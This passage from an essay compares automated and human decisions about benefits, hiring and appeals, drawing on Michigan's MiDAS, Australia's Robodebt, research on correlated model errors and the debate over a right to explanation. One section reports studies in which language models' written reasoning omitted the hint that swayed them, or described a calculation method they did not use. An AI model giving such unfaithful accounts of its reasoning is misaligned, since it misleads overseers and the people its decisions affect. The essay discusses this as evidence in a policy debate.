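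The example makes the officers look better than they are, because people who share training, manuals and managers also share mistakes. Suppose 5,000 of the claims are confusing, and officers wrongly refuse 62% of those but only 2% of the rest. They still wrongly refuse 5,000 people (3,100 + 1,900), but the second officer finds the same claims confusing, so 1,960 of them lose their appeals. The last column of the table shows this case, assuming that the system's 3,000 errors are all among the confusing claims.

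| Who decides, and who hears the appeal | Wrongly refused at first | Still refused if officers err independently | Still refused if officers find the same claims confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers, then officers | 5,000 | 250 | 1,960 |
| System, then the same system | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| System, then officers | 3,000 | **150** | **1,860** |

If p is the chance that an officer wrongly refuses a particular claim, the number of people wrongly refused twice is 100,000 times the average of p². For a given average error rate, this number is smallest when p is the same for every claim, so 250 was the best case for the officers. Real officials can do much worse. When asylum policy changed in the United States, most of the long-serving immigration judges became harsher at the same time.

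Appeals also help only the people who make them. If one person in ten appeals and officers err independently, 4,525 people lose out when officers make all the decisions, compared with 2,715 when the system decides first and officers hear the appeals. At that appeal rate, the system's lower error rate matters more than the quality of the appeal. More than 42% of people would have to appeal for officers alone to do better than a system that always rejects appeals.

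### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains how it worked. MiDAS compared benefit records with the wages employers reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't say in which weeks someone had earned the money, the software spread it evenly over all 13. A woman who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost her job and then claimed benefits would therefore seem to have earned $500 a week while claiming.

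MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an old address or to an online account that the person no longer had a reason to check. If the person didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if they ticked "I needed the money" as the reason for claiming, even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. The agency demanded $7,095 from Patti Jo Cahoo, plus a penalty of $28,380. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

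The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. According to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeals court ruling, this comes from a review of 22,000 findings. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes a fuller review of 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, for a total of about 44,000 false findings of fraud.

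These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims, so they can't be compared with the 3% in the example. In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment, but the person had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was not programmed to determine whether someone had lied.

The gap between 85% and 44% is weak evidence that people judged better than the computer. The investigators may have handled different kinds of cases, and the court found that staff could decide cases using the same if-then rules as the software. The two sides in the lawsuits also disagreed about how many cases the computer had decided alone.

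Appeals worked well for the few people who got one. Michigan Public (2016) reports that, according to the state's auditor, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. But appeals settled just 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and many people learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline to appeal. Michigan's system resembled the best arrangement in the example, in which people check the machine's decisions, but most victims' cases never reached a judge.

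The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, but refunds could not undo all the harm. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost their homes or went bankrupt, and some who were still failing credit checks years later. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people, more than eight years after the agency turned off the automated fraud findings.

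### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare, which depended on their income in each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and averaged it across the year's fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and nothing in the other six. Her average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income in every fortnight when she truthfully reported none.

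Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, and the government later cancelled or refunded A$1.76 billion of debts. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government pursued about 381,000 people for repayment, often through private debt collectors. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that an inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

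The government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, despite repeated warnings. By late 2016 the scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal, and was already under heavy public criticism. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal had rejected income averaging in numerous cases by November 2019. Each ruling helped only one person, and the formula stayed in use for everyone else.

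An appeal against an automated decision can reveal an error in thousands of other cases, but only if someone checks those cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the attention of senior officials. It also recommended publishing the rules behind automated decisions and considering a body to audit them. Compensation took even longer than stopping the scheme. A court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

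### How much of the blame belongs to people

Both schemes used simple arithmetic and rules that officials had chosen, and a clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistakes. Neither depended on anything like a modern AI model.

In Michigan, one of the contractors recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". According to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency also had a financial reason not to check the findings closely. Charette (2018) reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the new findings and fines raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year, and that it had planned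 to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs.

The Australian inquiry's report remarks on "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality" (extract published by Self-Employed Australia). Few of the people responsible faced personal consequences. In 2023, an appeals court rejected the claims against the Michigan agency's supervisors, ruling that they had not violated clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, 2023).

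These cases are therefore evidence against human judgment as well as against automation. People decided to treat a failure to reply as a sign of guilt and to accept an average as good enough, and they kept those rules after others had warned them. Anyone who cites Robodebt to show that people should make the decisions has to explain why the people in charge of it made such bad ones.

But automation also contributed to these failures. The reluctance of Michigan's staff had protected claimants, and the contractor treated it as a problem to remove. Sending 20,000 notices a week by hand takes many employees, any of whom might see that something is wrong and object. With software, a few officials can apply a bad rule without the cooperation of the people who would once have carried it out. Michigan's director did eventually turn off the automated findings, after employees told her that the system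 was finding fraud too often.

### When different models make the same mistake

An agency might try to avoid the problem by sending appeals to a different AI model. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

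In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, their majority would be right on more than 99% of yes-or-no questions. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a court without an answer key couldn't tell which model was right.

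*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared an OpenAI model with several Anthropic models on 46 difficult questions. All of the models got the same six questions wrong, and they tended to give their shared wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly, so confidence is not a reliable way to catch these errors. The sample is small and some of the questions may have been faulty, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between two companies' models as proof that an answer is right.

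Agreement on wrong answers in a multiple-choice test doesn't directly show how well an appeal would work. In a yes-or-no decision, two models that are both wrong always agree, so how well an appeal works depends on how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a more relevant measure, the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer.

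Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 3% of the 100,000 valid claims, and both refuse the same 2,000 people. Together they wrongly refuse 4,000 different people, so the measure is 50%. If people refused by one model could appeal to the other, 2,000 would still go without their money, compared with 90 if the models' mistakes were independent. An agency could find out which figure is closer to the truth by running both models on old claims whose right answers it knows.

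### Many institutions, one system

The same problem arises when different institutions rely on one supplier, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about four million job applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Pymetrics keeps the results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant at several employers.

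Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% failed the screening for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to get the risk of failing every screening below one in 1,000. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

The researchers contrast this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, whose decisions looked independent. But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, so even careful recruiters working separately would often reject the same people. The researchers' own study also has no data on who would have done the jobs well, so it shows that rejections tend to fall on the same people, but not how many were mistakes.

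*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes an argument by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that a shared system is unfair to people if it shuts them out everywhere, however accurate it is overall.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, have a good reply for hiring. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next one hires the runner-up.

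The reply is much weaker for public decisions, because most of them don't have a fixed number of places. A benefits agency should pay every valid claim, and a court should release every defendant who is safe to release. When a shared system wrongly refuses someone in those settings, nobody else is accepted instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm can exclude more people when everyone has to pass a fixed threshold.

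They take more seriously the objection that a monoculture wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of employers can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method any one of them would use alone. If they all rely on the same ranking, a good candidate whom it underrates never gets an independent assessment. Combining many algorithms into one could recover the lost information, but the Colombian results suggest that a simple vote won't do this when the models make the same mistakes.

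### Fixing an error everywhere at once

Consistent errors are easier to find and repair. Once someone notices that the system in the example refuses people with two part-time jobs, the agency can search for every such claim, reopen all 3,000 and change the rule. It cannot search for the officers' mistakes in the same way, because wrongly refused claims look like all the others.

Both scandals ended with this kind of repair. Michigan's reviewers overturned every fraud finding that rested on an unanswered questionnaire, and in 2020 Australia reduced all debts based on averaged income to zero. Nobody could do the same for asylum seekers who happened to get a strict judge, because no search would identify the ones another judge would have accepted.

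How much this advantage matters depends on how quickly the agency finds and corrects the fault. If the system wrongly refuses 3,000 people a year and the agency takes a month, about 250 people have to wait for their money. If it takes four years, as with Robodebt, the number is 12,000, and some of them will have lost things that back payment can't replace.

An agency can also look for faults before it uses a system. The Australian government could have tried income averaging on people whose fortnightly earnings it already knew, and counted the false debts it produced. An agency can test officers the same way, but they may decide differently when they know they are being tested, and the officers who replace them may decide differently too. A fixed formula will give the same result for the same claim in use as it did in the test.

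### Forgiving people and machines

Many people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Chicago Booth describes another experiment by Dietvorst, in which people believed that an algorithm would forecast better than they would but still chose human forecasts if they were told that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal. They judged the algorithm against that goal when they should have judged it against the human alternative.

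Other experiments found the opposite. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced forecasters were an exception, and ignoring the advice made them less accurate. Doctors in the more recent study of AI consultations trusted advice from AI about as much as advice from a specialist. The findings probably differ partly because Dietvorst's participants had watched the algorithm fail, while Logg's mostly hadn't.

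People can also trust a machine too much. Charette describes software that rated the disabilities of American veterans and gave many of them higher benefits than a human rater would have. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Conversable Economist quotes, thinks it is irrational to be less forgiving of algorithms if all you want is the right decision. He adds that it can make sense if you enjoy deciding or value the responsibility. That is a fair reason to choose your own investments, but a much worse one for an official who decides other people's claims. The claimant bears the cost of the extra errors, and the official gets the satisfaction. (Whether the claimant has a right to a human decision is a separate question.)

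A better reason for an agency to react more strongly to a system's mistake than to an officer's is that the system's mistake can be evidence of more errors. If an officer wrongly refuses a claim, it may have been a slip, and in the simple version of the example another officer would have a 95% chance of getting it right. If the system wrongly refuses the claim, it will refuse every other claim like it until someone changes the rule.

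That doesn't justify going back to the officers, however. The people in Dietvorst's experiments had already seen how often the model and the human were right, and another mistake by the model didn't change which had the better record. An agency that went back to its officers would also be replacing an error it now knows how to find with errors it doesn't know how to find. The sensible response to a system's error is to search for every case like it, and to pause the system in the meantime if it may be doing serious harm.

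## Whether people and machines owe the same reasons

Some people would want a human to decide even if a machine made fewer and less harmful mistakes. They argue that a person, unlike a machine, can explain a decision and answer for it.

### Explaining a decision and answering for it

Suppose an agency refuses a woman's claim for unemployment benefits. She may want an explanation of why it refused. She may want accountability, meaning that some person or body must answer for the decision and correct it if it was wrong. She may want to contest the decision by giving her side to someone who can change it. She may also want whoever decides to respect her as a person with something to say.

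An officer might honestly explain a refusal to someone who has no way to challenge it, and an agency might compensate someone for a wrong decision even though nobody can say why the software made it. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues for holding AI-assisted decisions to the existing standard of explanation, because the agency then remains fully responsible for the decision however it was reached. So the software doesn't need to be able to answer for the decision, as long as the agency must.

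A plan in Nevada shows how written reasons and a named official could become mostly a formality. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would read hearing transcripts and evidence, recommend a ruling on someone's unemployment benefits and supply the analysis. A human referee would then sign the ruling or revise it. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would get reasons and an official's name, but a referee with five minutes could hardly read the transcript. The reasons would be the referee's in name only, like the tired official's 200 approvals.

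### The double-standard argument

An AI system is opaque if nobody can fully work out how it gets from the facts to its answer. This is mostly a problem with neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of connections. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold these systems to a standard that people don't meet. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts their argument in three steps:

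1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If it is, the demand that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. So the demand is mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation of AI decisions, but disagree with other researchers about what the explanation should contain. In their example, Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. That explains her decision well, and nobody would ask for a description of her neurons. A judge's reasons for a sentence are longer but also consist of beliefs and aims. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, and distinguished it from the design stance, which explains how a thing's parts work together. Zerilli and colleagues think AI should give explanations roughly of the intentional type. An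 insurer's system might report that a driver's inexperience and frequent night trips raised his estimated risk of an accident.

Some critics worry that requiring machines to explain their decisions more fully than people do would keep useful systems out of courts and hospitals. In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords recommended letting regulators require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Patients would then get worse diagnoses in exchange for a kind of transparency that doctors don't provide either.

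### How well people know their own reasons

The first premise depends partly on how often people are wrong about why they decided something. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes experiments on "choice blindness" by the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues. They asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and then asked them to justify their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

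The face-choice experiment shows that someone can give a fluent, sincere explanation that can't be true. It doesn't show why people made their original choices, and choosing a face is trivial. Courts provide similar evidence. In the war-crimes appeal, for example, the judges' written reasons left out what apparently influenced them.

Peters accepts that people often invent reasons after deciding, but denies that this makes people as opaque as AI. He argues that giving a reason commits them to acting on it. In a follow-up to the experiment with faces, people who chose again between the same two photographs kept picking the one they had defended. In another study, researchers tricked people into thinking they had supported the opposite of a policy they favoured. Many still held the new attitude a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it. Likewise, a recruiter who says she rejected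 someone for lack of experience will probably feel bound to treat the next applicant the same way, and colleagues may criticise her if she doesn't. Even if the reason was false when she gave it, it can become true of her later decisions.

Many AI explanations come from a second program that infers how the first one reached its decision, and these explanations don't affect the first program. Suppose a system predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, but the explanation program lists age instead because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices the error.

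Peters identifies a real difference, but it benefits later applicants, not the applicant whom the recruiter rejected for an unstated reason. He also infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. Audits of noise make that inference doubtful. Pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice often disagreed with themselves, and no colleague would have noticed without comparing the two ratings. Peters is most likely to be right where colleagues regularly check one another's decisions, which is also where he makes his strongest claims.

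### How well AI models report their reasoning

Peters's contrast fits LLMs less well, because the same model can both make the decision and write the reasons for it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so what they write can affect the answer. An agency could also show a model the reasons the model gave in earlier cases, tell it to follow them, and test whether it did.

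A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which suggests that the hint had influenced it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

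Another Anthropic team traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Like the people who defended the wrong photograph, it gave a plausible explanation of something that hadn't happened.

These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model would leave out the real reason. But the percentages are still good evidence that a convincing explanation isn't enough. If a claimant's foreign name influenced a model as the hint did, the refusal letter might discuss only her employment record.

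A machine's explanations are easier to check than a person's. A researcher can give a model the same file a hundred times, changing only the name. A judge would remember the case, and her mood or workload might differ the second time. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) cites such tests to argue that machines aren't generally more opaque than people, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly either.

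The first premise therefore seems about right for an unsupported explanation from one person or one model, because neither is reliable, but it does not hold in every setting. A judge whose colleagues hold her to her reasons may be more transparent than an untested model, but less transparent than one that an agency tests thoroughly.

### Whether equal transparency would be enough

Even if people and machines were equally transparent, it might still be reasonable to ask more of machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue for this in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), using the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max 8, had an automatic system that adjusted its angle using a single sensor. The sensor failed, and the system pushed the nose down. An explanation from the intentional stance would be that the system "believed" the plane was climbing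 and "decided" to correct it. That explanation is accurate, but it omits the system's reliance on one sensor, which an engineer needs to know about to prevent another crash.

Explanations of design can matter for people too. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention a patient who swears at strangers because of a neurological disorder, which explains his behaviour better than any supposed wish to insult them. But scientists usually can't trace a person's decision to the brain's wiring, and can't easily change it, whereas engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for how algorithms decide than for how other people decide, and should hold algorithms to a higher standard by default.

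The benefit-fraud software in Michigan supports the case for explaining how a system is designed. A claimant gained little from learning that the agency believed she had hidden her earnings. She needed to know that the software had spread her wages evenly over 13 weeks, because that was the mistake she had to challenge. An ordinary person could have understood that explanation.

They also argue that some systems have no reasons anyone could put into words. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a complicated combination of the colours of several pixels that doesn't correspond to anything a person would call a belief about dogs. A second program could translate this into something readable, but nobody could be sure the translation was accurate. This is a serious problem for Zerilli and colleagues' proposal, though less serious when the proposal is applied to a benefits system whose inputs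 are already things like wages and dates.

The two sides are closer than they seem. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is desirable, and Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that its drawbacks can override their default in favor of it. They disagree mostly about how much accuracy to give up for transparency.

Hill rejects the second premise for another reason. He grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but argues that its hidden processes are more dangerous. In his extreme example, taken from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity, an AI might fulfil its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human official would choose to do. In his more ordinary example, people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. He considers human thinking acceptable despite its opacity because it is relatively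 stable, uniform and safe.

"Uniform" seems wrong given how much asylum judges in the same court differ, but a weaker version of Hill's point holds. Courts and agencies have had centuries to learn how officials go wrong, through laziness, prejudice or favouritism, and to design checks against it. They have had far less time to learn how a new model goes wrong, and its replacement may go wrong differently. This is a good reason to test and inspect AI more closely than people, but a weaker reason to give each claimant a longer explanation, because she would be unlikely to discover an unfamiliar fault by reading her own letter.

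### Whether decisions about people are a special case

In their 2024 essay *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi argue that when machines make decisions about people, they change what those decisions are about, rather than just deciding better or worse than humans would. They criticise what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the claim that machines should take over because people decide so badly.

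Solove and Matsumi raise three main concerns about automated decisions. Machines give more weight to facts that are easy to count, so grades and test scores may crowd out an applicant's unusual experience. Machines also have no emotions, which Solove and Matsumi, following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, regard as part of moral reasoning because emotions help people see what matters. Finally, many decisions have conflicting aims. A law school might use an algorithm to find students who will pass the bar exam and get well-paid jobs. The algorithm could then overlook someone who would become a journalist or take a low-paid public interest job, because nobody set it up to count those careers as good results.

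The first reason is weaker now that LLMs can read both an applicant's grades and her essay, though they still can't use what nobody has written down. The second is hard to assess because emotion can help people but can also mislead them, as sympathy seems to have done in the war-crimes appeal.

The third reason is the most important for comparing people with machines. Solove and Matsumi point out that a verdict of guilt can be accurate but the length of a prison sentence can't, because the right length depends on what punishment is for. Giving the decision to a judge or a machine doesn't settle that question. Judges disagree about the answer, and using a machine may hide the fact that someone had to choose one. Lawmakers therefore have reason to debate the conflicting aims openly, whoever applies the result.

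### The case for a right to a human decision

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that a risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Huq, a law professor, concludes that people should not have a general right to a human decision.

Huq starts with Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. She was cleared only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that a single case like hers is a misleading basis for a right to human review, because human reviewers may add more errors than they remove. He cites the differences between judges, which widened after federal sentencing guidelines became advisory. The same worry applies to doctors who correct AI.

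Huq is also sceptical of the argument from dignity. An official who rushes through a claimant's failings, and perhaps dislikes her, may humiliate her more than a machine would. People who hope a human will show mercy don't have a right to it, since by definition an official may refuse it. Huq suggests that the remaining wish to deal with a person may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which our children may not share.

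That is too dismissive. Someone may want a hearing because she thinks the state owes its citizens a chance to take part in decisions about them, even if taking part changes nothing. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan holds a similar view. Huq says he doesn't find it compelling, but admits he may have no complete answer. His point about humiliation shows that a bad hearing can fail to respect people, but the state may still owe them a good one.

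Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to mean that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the usual standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. But Huq limits his argument to high-volume predictions with plenty of past data, and thinks machines are not suited to decisions with a moral component. Solove and Matsumi quote him on this, so they disagree with him less than the titles of the two articles suggest.

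### What European law grants

The best-known version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation does not apply to criminal investigations.

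Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened these rights. In 2023 the court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on the result. In 2025 it held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. This is fairly close to what Zerilli and colleagues wanted, except that the explanation must describe what the system really did.

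The law is less clear about what the human has to do. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* points out that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Warning reviewers about a tool's limits may not help much. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which the warnings that Wisconsin requires about a risk tool had no significant effect on participants' decisions.

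Article 22 may also become weaker. The European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider package. In an interview in Vorniceanu (2026), *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues that a company could then justify automation simply by having designed its service that way. The EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, but the GDPR changes are not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October, and The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own.

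### What greater accuracy could outweigh

Many people want explanations because they help find mistakes, but greater accuracy can outweigh that benefit. Suppose an opaque system wrongly refuses 2,000 of 100,000 valid claims, and a system that gives clear explanations wrongly refuses 3,000. If the explanations help half of the people wrongly refused get the decision corrected, but only a tenth manage it with the opaque system, then 1,500 people remain wrongly refused under the clear system and 1,800 under the opaque one. The clear system is therefore better, despite its extra initial errors. If it wrongly refused 5,000 people, 2,500 would remain wrongly refused, and the opaque system would be better.

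A research team quoted by The Psychologist warns that it could harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom "we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine rightly adds that somebody first has to show that the algorithm is more accurate. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, had such evidence about a tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to public pressure and went back to having people choose where to dig, and they found far fewer defective pipes. The residents deserved an explanation of where the city was digging, but probably not if that meant leaving more bad pipes in the ground.

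Accuracy can't replace accountability or a chance to contest the decision. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, fewer people need a remedy, but the one person it fails needs it just as much. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions alongside rules for whole systems, because good overall results don't help that person. Accountability and a chance to contest don't require a human to make the first decision. An agency can automate that step and still hear challenges and take responsibility for its mistakes.

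Evidence of accuracy also can't settle what a decision is for, or refute someone who believes that the state owes people a human hearing whatever the result. It can only show how hearings affect the number of errors. If human decisions led to 2,000 more wrongful refusals a year, a defender of hearings would have to explain why those 2,000 people should be wrongly refused for the sake of a form of respect that some of them might not want. One answer is to tell claimants both error rates and let them choose. That would be fair for benefits, where the claimant bears most of the risk, but not for bail, where a person wrongly released can injure someone who had no say in the choice.
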